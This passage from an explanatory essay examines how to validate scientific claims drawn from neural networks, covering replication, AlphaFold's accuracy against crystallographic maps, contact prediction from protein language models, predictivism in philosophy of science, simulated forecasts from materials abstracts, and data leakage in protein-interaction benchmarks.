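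Repeating the readout filters out features that depend on a single training run, including some meaningful ones, but it can't reveal that the data are misleading. Several networks would all learn a strong artefact in the training data, so a feature that tracked storage time might reappear with every seed. Researchers can also report repeats selectively. Vaccaro describes a researcher who announces the same finding in three models from different families. Someone who tested nine models could choose among 84 sets of three, so this is a convincing robustness check only if the researcher names the models beforehand or reports all of them.

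### Independent replication

The most demanding substitute is for another team to test the claim on people it recruited itself. This can catch flukes, flexible analysis and the quirks of one cohort, whether or not anyone registered the first study. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. While 97 per cent of the original studies had reported significant results, only 36 per cent of the replications did, and the replications' effects were about half as large.

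Replication can miss an error that both teams make. Devezer and colleagues simulated a study in which the true effect was 20 but the researchers ignored errors in their measurements. A sample of 100 gave a 95 per cent interval from 7.94 to 12.37, which excludes the true effect. With some combinations of measurement error and effect size, a false result replicated almost perfectly. If hospitals everywhere tend to store patients' samples longer than volunteers' samples, the claim about short fragments could replicate in every country. A second team would learn more by changing how it collects the blood than by copying the first team's procedure.

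Replication is also slow and expensive for claims about patients, and few teams want to repeat someone else's study. Søgaard and colleagues' argument is stronger in language research, where another group can often rerun an experiment within days.

### Public code and logs

Machine-learning researchers often publish their code, which helps outsiders find bugs and try other settings. Some think this makes preregistration unnecessary, because others can check the result. But Vaccaro argues that shared code shows only the analysis the researchers kept. Someone else can reproduce an AUROC of 0.72 exactly without learning that the team tried seven other analyses first. Reviewers, who are short of time, would have to discover those alternatives themselves.

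A log of every run would fill this gap. Donkin and Szollosi think that researchers should be open about what they did and observed, without the rest of preregistration, and software can record each run automatically. If readers could see from a log that an analyst had tested 1,000 features, they could apply the stricter threshold themselves. They could also see whether she had opened the held-out data more than once. A log doesn't restrict the search, so it is the least burdensome of these substitutes for someone exploring a network. It is incomplete if she works outside the logged system, and much of the searching in interpretability is done by scrolling through features and their diagnoses by eye.

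## The view that only the model's outputs need testing

Logs, registration and repeated searches can make a claim read out of a network more trustworthy. Some people would avoid the need for these safeguards by testing only the network's outputs. A network trained on scientific data already makes predictions, and researchers can compare those with measurements without looking inside it.

The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. AlphaFold takes the amino acid sequence and predicts the positions of the atoms. Once a laboratory has determined the real shape, anyone can measure how far the prediction is from it. Reading a hypothesis out of a network adds several steps, such as naming a feature, and a mistake at any of them can turn a correct prediction into a false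 claim.

*Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, presents this argument before opposing it. AlphaFold is highly accurate but offers no explanation that a person could reason from. The US government spends over $50 billion a year on its two main science agencies and about $200 million on its arts endowment, so the public is presumably paying for useful results, not the pleasure of understanding. If predictions alone lead to new drugs, the public will probably be satisfied.

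### Checking AlphaFold against experiments

Crystallographers fire X-rays at a protein crystal and use the diffraction pattern to compute a map of where its electrons are. They fit a model of the atoms into this map and deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Researchers usually score a prediction against the deposited model, but when the two disagree, the deposited model could be wrong.

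Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, therefore compared AlphaFold's predictions with the maps themselves, which they computed without using the deposited models. They started with 215 structures from the six months to May 2022, after AlphaFold's release, and ran most of their tests on the 102 with the best maps. They used AlphaFold's predictions to produce the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

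The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the deposited models. Some of the mismatch came from bending over long distances, since the correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers smoothly warped each prediction towards the deposited model. Predictions typically differed from the deposited models by 1.0 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), while PDB structures of the same protein in different crystals typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, so the flexibility of proteins explains only part of the error. About 7 per cent of the predicted side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's backbone, clearly contradicted the map, compared with 2 per cent for the pairs of crystals. The errors were just as common among the amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion.

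AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how backbone errors varied with this score.

| Confidence score | Median error (ångströms) | Share with an error above 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein in another crystal | 0.3 | 5% |

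The score is a useful guide, but one in ten of the most confident positions was still off by more than 2 ångströms, which could mislead someone trying to fit a drug into the protein. The sample was also easier than most, with 86 per cent of amino acids scoring above 90, compared with 36 per cent across all human proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

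Predictions can also help with the experiment. An X-ray detector records the strength of the diffracted rays but not their phases, and crystallographers need both to compute a map. In molecular replacement, they borrow approximate phases from a structure that closely resembles the unknown one. In 2021, Flower and Hurley used a computer-generated model in this way for ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked even where every search model derived from the Protein Data Bank had failed. Crystallographers can then feed the improved structure back into AlphaFold. In *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction*, this reduced the typical error from 1.0 to 0.7 ångströms.

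Checks published in 2025 and 2026 covered harder cases and found more errors. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold-based methods succeeded on 35 per cent of 92 proteins that can switch between two folds and whose alternative folds were in the training data. They succeeded on only one of seven proteins outside the training data. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a competing model, reports results for AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. On one public benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed small molecules accurately and in a physically valid way in 74 per cent of cases when the best of five attempts counted. On another, where only its most confident answer counted, it did so in 60 per cent.

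*AI‐Based Prediction of PROTAC‐ and Molecular Glue‐Mediated Ternary Complexes* compared AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-2 on complexes in which a small molecule holds two proteins together. For one complex, both programs predicted nearly the same wrong arrangement, about 6 ångströms from the real one. So two networks can produce similar wrong outputs, just as they can produce similar wrong readouts.

Researchers can catch some errors without an experiment. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that programs like AlphaFold 3 still produce overlapping atoms, strained bonds and mirror-image versions of molecules, all of which a computer can detect. But researchers can find most errors only by comparing the output with a measurement. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identified 551 human proteins with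 long stretches that looked realistic despite AlphaFold's low confidence. Only 35 had an experimental structure that covered enough of the doubtful region to check it.

### Contacts read from protein language models

Protein language models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences, allow a more direct comparison between readouts and outputs. Their training data contains no protein structures, but analysts can extract contacts (pairs of amino acids that touch in the folded protein) from the models.

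The information comes from evolution. If two amino acids touch and one mutates, a matching change in the other may keep the protein stable, so the two positions tend to change together across related proteins. Older programs such as Gremlin align the sequences of related proteins and fit a statistical model to these joint changes.

In *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) looked for contacts in the attention maps of the language model ESM-1b. An attention map is a table of how much the network draws on each position when it processes every other position. ESM-1b has 660 units called attention heads, and each produces its own map. The method has four steps.

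1. The analyst runs a protein's sequence through the model and collects the 660 maps.
2. She makes each map symmetric, since contact has no direction, and subtracts the score that each pair would get just because one of its positions scores highly with everything.
3. A logistic regression combines the maps into a probability that two positions touch. Rao and colleagues fitted it to only 20 proteins with known structures, and it used 102 of the 660 heads.
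4. She ranks the pairs by probability and checks the highest against the known structure.

For a protein with 300 amino acids, the main test counted how many of the 300 highest-ranked pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain were real contacts. The table gives the average over 14,842 other proteins.

| Method | Real contacts among the top pairs |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, using the language model's training sequences | 31.3% |
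| Gremlin, using its best collection of sequences | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to one protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted to Gremlin's predictions | 39.9% |

The regression can't have learned to recognise contacts from one protein, so the information must already have been in the attention maps. A six-layer model from the same family scored only 13.2 per cent with the same procedure, which suggests that the regression contributes little. In one protein that works as a pair of identical copies, the model wrongly predicted contacts within a copy that do exist between the two copies.

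The categorical Jacobian, which Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, introduced, needs no known structures at all. The analyst replaces each amino acid in the sequence with each of the 20 possible ones and records how the model's scores change at every position. For a protein with 200 amino acids, this means 4,000 altered sequences. Let $J_{i,a,j,b}$ be the change in the score of amino acid $b$ at position $j$ when amino acid $a$ replaces the original at position $i$. The strength of the link between the two positions is

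$$c_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20}J_{i,a,j,b}^2}$$

The analyst then applies the same correction as before for positions that score highly with everything. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins with a newer model, ESM-2, counting only half as many top pairs per protein. On average, 80 per cent of these pairs were real contacts, compared with 67 per cent for a standard statistical model of related sequences and 87 per cent for a contact predictor that other researchers had trained on known structures. The method may not work as well elsewhere, since *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* found it noisy on language models of RNA.

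These are successful readouts, but people who would test only outputs can fairly reply that the PDB already contained the answers. Each contact is a prediction about one pair of positions, and the researchers scored it as they would any output. The categorical Jacobian even uses only the network's inputs and outputs. No similar archive exists for checking a claim such as the one about DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease.

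### What a tested claim adds

Testing an output directly checks only that output. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that in May 2026 researchers at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's Biohub released 1.1 billion structures predicted by their model ESMFold2, more than any laboratory can check. Researchers can estimate an average error rate from a sample, as Terwilliger and colleagues did, but it applies only to proteins like those in the sample. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist quoted in the article, wondered how well ESMFold2 would handle proteins very different from known ones.

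Zhang and colleagues found a case that an average can miss. Cells sometimes skip part of a gene and make a shortened version of a protein. For a version of the protein myoglobin that lacks two helices, AlphaFold and two programs based on language models predicted nearly the same shape as in the full protein. That shape would leave a water-repelling patch exposed where the missing helices would be, so the shortened protein probably doesn't fold that way. AlphaFold's confidence in one such structure in a public database was 94.3. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody had measured the real shapes of these shortened proteins.

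They then studied how ESM-2 predicts contacts. They hid all of a protein except two touching segments of 11 amino acids, and gradually revealed more of the sequence. Revealing about 16 neighbours on the outer side of each segment was enough to recover half the contacts between nearby segments, and was about three times as effective as revealing amino acids at random. They concluded that the model looks up pairs of short sequence patterns that tend to go together, rather than working out how the whole chain folds.

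This conclusion gives reason to expect errors on any protein that keeps the patterns but loses something else it needs to fold, including proteins nobody has tested. But it is a claim about the model, and strange outputs led Zhang and colleagues to it. A claim about the world could also cover new cases. If Pleiades misdiagnoses patients at a new hospital, doctors learn only that it doesn't work there. If they also find that the difference in fragment length disappears once storage times match, they learn that storage probably caused the original result.

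### A model that predicted orbits without learning gravity

Both sides can cite the results in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained over 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

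To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics or only the shapes of orbits, they trained it further on 100 small, artificial tasks. In each task the right answer depended only on the planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine its motion. Let $m_D(x)$ be the network's answer for orbit $x$ after training on task $D$. Their measure of how similarly it treats two orbits is

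$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\left(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j)\right)^2$$

A value near zero means that the network gives the two orbits almost the same answer in every task. Vafa and colleagues compared these values with those of a simple model that received the true state. A network that relied on Newton's quantities would have produced values similar to the simple model's. But the network they tested often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with similar states.

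They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity on each planet, then used a program to search for formulas that summarise its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a model that had the true state, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

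Those who want to test claims conclude from this that a network can pass a demanding test of its outputs without having learned the principle behind them. The Transmitter's essay makes this point and adds that astronomers predicted the planets well for a thousand years by adding circles to circles. Newton's law hardly improved the predictions, but it also explained falling apples and the tides.

The findings of Vafa and colleagues support testing only outputs, because they found the problem by giving the network new tasks and checking its answers, without examining its internals. On this view, someone who wants forces should test the predicted forces. The result also suggests that a successful predictor may not contain a law to read out, since this network seems to have had no single law. Testing any of the five formulas on another sample would have shown that it was wrong, but the analyst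 would still have had no true law to report.

The method is of limited use for discovery because the tester must already know which laws to test for. Vafa and colleagues knew Newton's mechanics, but nobody has an equivalent for Alzheimer's disease. Their result also doesn't show that networks in general can't learn such laws. They mention an earlier study that recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates how such built-in assumptions affect what a network learns.

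### What would settle the disagreement

Researchers could settle much of this by giving two teams the same budget for the same kind of experiment. One team would choose its experiments using hypotheses read out of a network, and the other would use only the network's outputs. If the second team's predictions held up as often, the readouts would be unnecessary. The comparison should include cases unlike the training data, because a general claim ought to have the advantage there.

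Movva and colleagues made part of this comparison and found that their method did worse without the SAE. But they tested their hypotheses on existing texts rather than in new experiments, and they didn't compare the hypotheses with the plain outputs of a network trained to predict the outcome.

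## Does it matter that the prediction came first?

When researchers read contacts out of protein language models, laboratories had already solved the structures that confirmed them. Many people would find the result more convincing if laboratories had solved the structures afterwards, even if all the contacts and structures were the same. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this reaction makes sense. A hypothesis accommodates data if someone built it to fit data she already had, and predicts data if she proposed it without them. Predictivism is the view that predicted data support a hypothesis more strongly than accommodated data.

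### The case that timing is irrelevant

Opponents of predictivism hold that how strongly data support a hypothesis depends only on the content of the hypothesis and the data. On this view, if one person proposes a hypothesis before an experiment and another proposes the same one afterward, the experiment supports it equally in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this view to John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar".

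John Maynard Keynes explained in 1921 why predictions nevertheless seem special. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason to believe it, and that reason adds support. A guess made without such a reason gains no support from coming first.

Some predictivists went further and claimed that data can't support a hypothesis built to fit them. Colin Howson refuted this with the example of an urn of black and white tickets. Suppose someone draws a ticket at random 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. The hypothesis that 27 to 33 per cent of the tickets are black is built to fit these draws, and they support it very well.

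### Predicting coin tosses

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, compares two people, here called Alice and Beth. Alice watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, then lists the results and predicts that toss 100 will be heads. Beth writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match her list. Both women assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. But the people Maher asked gave Alice's prediction for toss 100 a probability of about a half and Beth's a probability near 1. Beth must have some way of predicting tosses, while Alice has given no sign of one.

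Let $r$ be the probability, before any tosses, that Beth has an infallible method, and assume that otherwise she is guessing. After $n$ correct forecasts, the probability that she has a method is

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,2^{-n}}$$

The table shows how quickly this grows from a prior of one in a million.

| Correct forecasts so far | Probability that Beth has a method | Probability that her next forecast is right |
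|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| 20 | 51% | 76% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 99.95% |

Alice stays in the top row no matter how many tosses she watches. The calculation uses only Bayes' theorem, so it answers the objection that timing has no place in logic. The fact that Beth made her forecasts in advance is evidence about the reliability of whatever produced them. Maher concludes that how someone arrived at a hypothesis is relevant to whether it is true, which many philosophers had denied. It follows that if a readout procedure has a record of correct forecasts, people have a reason to believe its next claim. A first success is much weaker evidence of reliability.

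The advantage of prediction disappears if people already know how reliable the method is. If they were certain that Beth was guessing, they would attribute her 99 successes to luck and give her forecast for toss 100 an even chance of being right. Marc Lange pointed out that if the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails, Alice's forecast for toss 100 is also about as credible as Beth's, because anyone can see the pattern. So accommodation is less of a disadvantage when the data show an obvious regularity.

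### Fudging, free parameters and overfitting

Other philosophers trace the value of prediction to faults that are common in hypotheses built to fit known results. Peter Lipton's example is fudging. Chemists once believed that burning substances release phlogiston, and then found that some substances gain weight when they burn. To save the theory, they proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Someone who had to fit an awkward result may not notice how strained her explanation is, while someone who predicted the result had no reason to strain. A perfect judge of theories could ignore the timing and look for fudging directly, but scientists don't judge perfectly, particularly when the work is their own.

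John Worrall's concern is with free parameters, the numbers that a theory leaves open. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. An experimenter can find it by shining the light through two narrow slits and measuring the distance between the bright bands on a screen:

$$\text{distance between bands} = \frac{\lambda L}{d}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $L$ is the distance to the screen and $d$ is the distance between the slits. If the slits are 0.5 millimetres apart and the screen is 1 metre away, bands 1.18 millimetres apart give a wavelength of 590 nanometres. This measurement hardly tests the theory, because a different band spacing would have given a different wavelength. But the theory now implies that slits 0.25 millimetres apart will give bands 2.36 millimetres apart, and measuring those bands could contradict it.

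Worrall doesn't think it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. Astronomers had known since antiquity that planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but this still supports Copernicus's theory because it follows directly from the earth overtaking other planets, whereas Ptolemy had to add extra circles to produce it. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher's account gives no scientifically significant role to the order of theory and evidence, and is at best a less well-formulated version of Worrall's own.

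In these terms, Goodfire used data from 81 people to fix a parameter, the fragment lengths to use. Those data support a claim about those lengths only if there is independent reason to think that Alzheimer's disease affects fragment length at all. The results from the 25 people in the second cohort count in full if Goodfire really made no choices using their data, even if their diagnoses were years old.

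Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, locate the problem in noise. Measurements contain errors, so a theory that fits them too closely has probably fitted the errors as well. They use a score by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that estimates how accurately a model will predict new data:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version of the model}) - k$$

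A model's score is its log-probability minus $k$, its number of adjustable parameters, and higher scores are better. In their example, Annie builds a theory using all the data, while Penny builds hers using part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Suppose Annie's model has eight parameters and a log-probability of −40, and Penny's has three parameters and a log-probability of −43. Annie's model fits better, but it scores −48 and Penny's scores −46.

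Anyone who can calculate both scores gains nothing from knowing who made a prediction. For someone who doesn't know the theories or the methods behind them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit. Hitchcock and Sober therefore suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

### Mendeleev's elements

The standard historical case is the periodic table. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 elements in his table by atomic weight, found that their properties recurred, and left gaps where the pattern required an unknown element. He described three of the missing elements in detail. Chemists were sceptical, as they had been in 1866, when John Newlands presented a similar pattern and someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order.

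Within a decade, chemists had found two of the three elements, gallium and scandium, and they began to expect the third, germanium, which Clemens Winkler discovered in 1886. Maher argues that only the success of the predictions can explain this change of attitude, because going from 62 known elements that fitted the pattern to 64 would otherwise have made little difference.

Historians disagree about whether the predictions persuaded chemists. Stephen Brush found that scientists gave no special weight to predicted results in several other cases, including the bending of starlight, but he concluded that Mendeleev's predictions helped his table win acceptance. Eric Scerri and Worrall disputed this in 2001 and argued that the episode fits Worrall's account. Maher mentions that the Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, before the discovery of germanium. But Mendeleev shared the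 medal with Lothar Meyer, who had published a similar table without such detailed predictions, so the award is weak evidence that predictions mattered most.

### What a date adds to a readout

Few philosophers now defend the idea that it is valuable in itself for a prediction to come first. Roger White, who defends a stronger form of predictivism, calls it uncontroversial that a successful prediction can be a sign of something else that matters. So the more a reader can already see of that other thing, the less it helps to know that the prediction came first.

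A reader can see very little of how an analyst read a hypothesis out of a neural network, because published code and logs leave out the features the analyst dismissed by eye and the names the analyst tried. Those choices act like uncounted free parameters.

Choosing the best of several analyses after seeing the results can greatly weaken a test. Suppose a true claim passes a test 90 per cent of the time and a false one passes 5 per cent of the time. If a team tries ten independent analyses and reports the best, a false claim will pass about 40 per cent of the time and a true one almost always.

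| What the reader knows | Passes if true | Passes if false | Probability after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team ran one analysis, fixed in advance | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| The team ran ten and reported the best | 100% | 40% | 12% |
| Either is equally likely | 95% | 23% | 18% |

A prediction with a trustworthy date lets the reader use the top row instead of the bottom one. A complete record showing that the team ran only one analysis would do the same without a date, but readouts rarely have complete records.

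The prediction also has to come before the result is known. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who already has her data, announces what the result will be and then obtains it again. People feel that she has cheated, and one natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has.

### Forecasts from old abstracts

Waiting for new results takes years, so researchers sometimes simulate a forecast. They train a network only on records from before a certain date and compare its suggestions with later results. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* for thermoelectrics, materials that turn temperature differences into electricity.

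They collected 3.3 million scientific abstracts and kept the 1.5 million that a classifier judged relevant to inorganic materials. A small network, Word2vec, learned to predict the words that appear near each word. Its weights for each word form an embedding of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar embeddings. The network treated chemical formulas as words too, so the researchers could measure how similar a material's embedding was to the embedding of "thermoelectric". The test had four steps.

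1. They trained a separate network on the abstracts published before each of 18 cut-off years, from 2001 to 2018.
2. They set aside every material that had already appeared in the same abstract as "thermoelectric" or a related term.
3. They ranked the remaining materials by similarity to "thermoelectric" and took the top 50 as predictions.
4. They counted how many of the 50 later appeared in an abstract with a thermoelectric keyword.

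On average, researchers were eight times more likely to study one of the top 50 as a thermoelectric within five years than a random unstudied material. They were three times more likely to study it than a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that most thermoelectrics need. The method gave similar trends for solar-cell materials, ferroelectrics and topological insulators.

The network trained on abstracts from before 2009 ranked copper gallium telluride among its top five thermoelectric candidates. Researchers reported it in 2012, and by 2019 it was one of the best thermoelectrics known. Two others appeared in the literature as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the cut-off. By the time of the article, nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements.

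The cut-off kept later discoveries from the network but not from the researchers, who could already have known the outcomes when they chose the method and how to score it. They tuned the network on word analogies rather than on its forecasts, which reduces the risk that known outcomes influenced their choices. The collection of abstracts was also incomplete. Among the first 150 predictions of the network trained on all years, 48 were materials that other researchers had already studied in papers missing from the collection. Some materials counted as successes in the simulated forecasts may therefore have been studied before the cut-off.

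A more serious objection is that the test measures what scientists study, not what works. An abstract reporting that a material is a poor thermoelectric would count as a success. Scientists often choose their next material because it resembles one that has worked, and a network that learns from their abstracts can pick up the same habit. One of the 2009 predictions, rhenium disulfide, rose sharply in the rankings in 2015, just after a record result for tin selenide, which is also a layered material. Anubhav Jain said in a news release from Berkeley Lab, where the team worked, that the algorithm could find "things that people should study but haven't studied so far", but the simulated forecasts show only that people went on to study them.

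Tshitoyan and colleagues also ran two tests of physical performance. The quality of a thermoelectric depends on

$$zT = \frac{S^2\sigma T}{\kappa}$$

where $S$ is the voltage it produces per degree of temperature difference, $\sigma$ and $\kappa$ measure how well it conducts electricity and heat, and $T$ is the temperature. The numerator without $T$, $S^2\sigma$, is called the power factor. In quantum-mechanical calculations, the top ten predictions had an average power factor of 40.8 (in microwatts per square kelvin per centimetre), compared with 11.5 for all the unstudied candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The network had never seen these calculations, so this is good evidence that it had learned more than what was fashionable. But there were only ten materials, and a high power factor is of little use in a material that conducts heat too well.

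They then compared the network's ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. The rank correlation was 0.59 for the power factor and 0.52 for $zT$. The quantum-mechanical calculations did worse, with a correlation of 0.31 for the power factor. However, these materials had already been measured, and the network's training data, which included abstracts up to 2018, may have contained the results. The comparison therefore can't show that the network would have identified good materials in advance.

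A better simulated forecast would score each material by its measured $zT$ and include the failures. It would also compare the network's list with one a materials scientist might have made in the same year, since beating a random choice is easy.

Tshitoyan and colleagues suggest extending the method to newer language models, which can handle negation. But a team that uses a ready-made model can't choose its training cut-off, and can count only discoveries made after that date. With a recent model, there has been little time for such discoveries. An earlier cut-off allows a longer test but gives the network less to learn from. In the thermoelectric study, networks trained on larger, more recent collections made better predictions.

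## Is the held-out data independent of the training data?

A cut-off date keeps later results out of a network's training data, but a new result may closely resemble an old one. Suppose a laboratory publishes the structure of a mouse protein in 2026, and a network was trained on data from before 2024 that included the structure of the almost identical human protein. The network can get the mouse structure right by copying the human one, so the test doesn't show how well it predicts the structures of unfamiliar proteins.

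Errors of this kind are common. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) covers 22 papers that describe mistakes in the use of machine learning across 17 scientific fields. All 22 reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. These counts don't show how often leakage occurs, because Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for papers about errors. They consider the total a lower bound, since most of the 22 papers were based on checks of the articles only, not the code. Princeton University's running list of such cases, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

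Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars, some of which had reported that complex models were far better at this than logistic regression. All the studies that reported this had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

### How test data come to depend on training data

Duplicates are the simplest way for held-out data to depend on the training data. A database may list the same case twice, and a random split can put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. Analysts also create duplicates when they copy rare cases to balance a data set before splitting it. Near duplicates are harder to find, because a search for identical records misses them. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images. It trained and tested on different images of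 the same patients, although its claim was about new patients.

During evolution, genes get copied and then slowly change, so proteins come in families whose members have similar sequences, shapes and functions. If a random split puts members of the same family in both the training and test sets, a network can label the test proteins by their similarity to the training proteins. Researchers working with DNA often hold out whole chromosomes, but this doesn't fully separate the data, because many stretches of DNA have close relatives on other chromosomes.

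Drug molecules also come in families, because chemists usually start from a promising compound and make dozens of variants. A network that trained on 30 variants can predict how strongly the 31st binds to a protein without having learned anything about binding.

A foundation model may have trained on the test sequences without their labels. For example, an analyst might fit a probe to 800 proteins with known functions and test it on 200 others, when the protein language model trained on the sequences of all 1,000. The probe was not fitted to the functions of the 200, but the language model's activations may still represent those proteins better than they would represent a protein outside its training data.

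Labels can also leak from the training data into the test data. Many labels in protein databases come from software that finds a similar protein someone has studied and copies its label. If the studied protein is in the training data and the protein with the copied label is in the test data, a network that compares sequences will give the same answer as the software. The test will count that answer as correct even if the copied label is wrong.

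Two cohorts with different patients can still have the same quirks in their data if they share a clinic, laboratory or sequencing machine. Kapoor and Narayanan describe models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but didn't work on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Testing the models on a second cohort from the first hospital would not have revealed this problem. The two cohorts in Goodfire's test of fragment length both came from Oxford studies, so they may share some quirks.

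Finally, the input may contain the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure using data that included whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure. This is harder to notice with a language model, because the answer may be in its training text, in an uploaded document or in the wording of a scientist's question.

### Why 1,000 test items may count as 50

Test items can also depend on each other. Suppose 1,000 test proteins come from 50 families of 20, and a model is either right about every member of a family or wrong about every member. The test then gives only 50 separate results, each repeated 20 times.

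Relatives are usually less alike than that. Let $n$ be the number of test items, $m$ the number in each family and $\rho$ the correlation between the results for two members of the same family. If $\rho$ is 0, the result for one member says nothing about the result for another, and if it is 1, they are always the same. When $\rho$ is above 0, the number of correct answers in a family varies more than it would for $m$ unrelated items, and its variance is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as large. The test is therefore only as precise as a test with this many independent items:

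$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this to the 1,000 proteins, for a model with a measured accuracy of 80 per cent.

| Correlation within families | Effective number of proteins | 95% margin for the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 345 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 95 | ±8.0 points |
| 1 | 50 | ±11.1 points |

Even a weak correlation between items removes two thirds of the information. Hoeffding's bound also assumes independent items, and with only 50 it no longer rules out an error of 5 points.

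Related items within the test set make the measured accuracy less precise but don't bias it. Test items related to items in the training set usually make the measured accuracy too high, and adding more test items of the same kind doesn't correct this.

### Protein interactions

Proteins often work by attaching to one another, and biologists would like to predict from two amino acid sequences whether the proteins interact. Researchers typically report accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent for deep networks on this task. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retrained six published networks on seven widely used yeast and human data sets to find out why the accuracies are so high. They considered three explanations. The networks might recognise matching patterns in the sequences, such as binding sites. They might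 learn which proteins have many recorded interactions and predict that those proteins interact with everything. Or they might find similar proteins in the training data and copy their interactions.

To test the second explanation, Bernett and colleagues scrambled the training data but left the test data unchanged. Each protein kept roughly the same number of partners, but the partners were random, so the training data contained no information about which proteins really fit together. Accuracy fell only slightly on most data sets, and some networks still reached up to 97 per cent.

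A calculation shows how this is possible. In one human data set, 87 per cent of the interacting test pairs included a protein that had appeared mostly or only in interacting pairs during training. For non-interacting pairs the corresponding figure was 86 per cent. A program that used this shortcut wherever it could and guessed otherwise would be right about

$$0.865 + \frac{1-0.865}{2} \approx 0.93$$

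or 93 per cent of the pairs. Bernett and colleagues did this calculation for three data sets, which the table compares with the accuracy that earlier papers had reported.

| Data set | Median accuracy in earlier papers | Expected from the shortcut alone |
|---|---|---|
| HUANG | 98.4% | 93.3% |
| PAN | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| RICHOUX-STRICT | 77.3% | 72.8% |

Richoux and colleagues designed the test set in the last row to exclude proteins with many partners, but nearly half of its proteins still appeared in the training data.

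Bernett and colleagues divided all yeast and human proteins into two blocks, so that proteins in different blocks had dissimilar sequences. They trained the networks on pairs from one block and tested them on pairs from the other. No method did much better than guessing. The drop came from removing the overlap, not from the smaller training set. The division had roughly halved the training data, but when the researchers trained the networks on a similar number of pairs that included proteins from both blocks, most of them did very well again.

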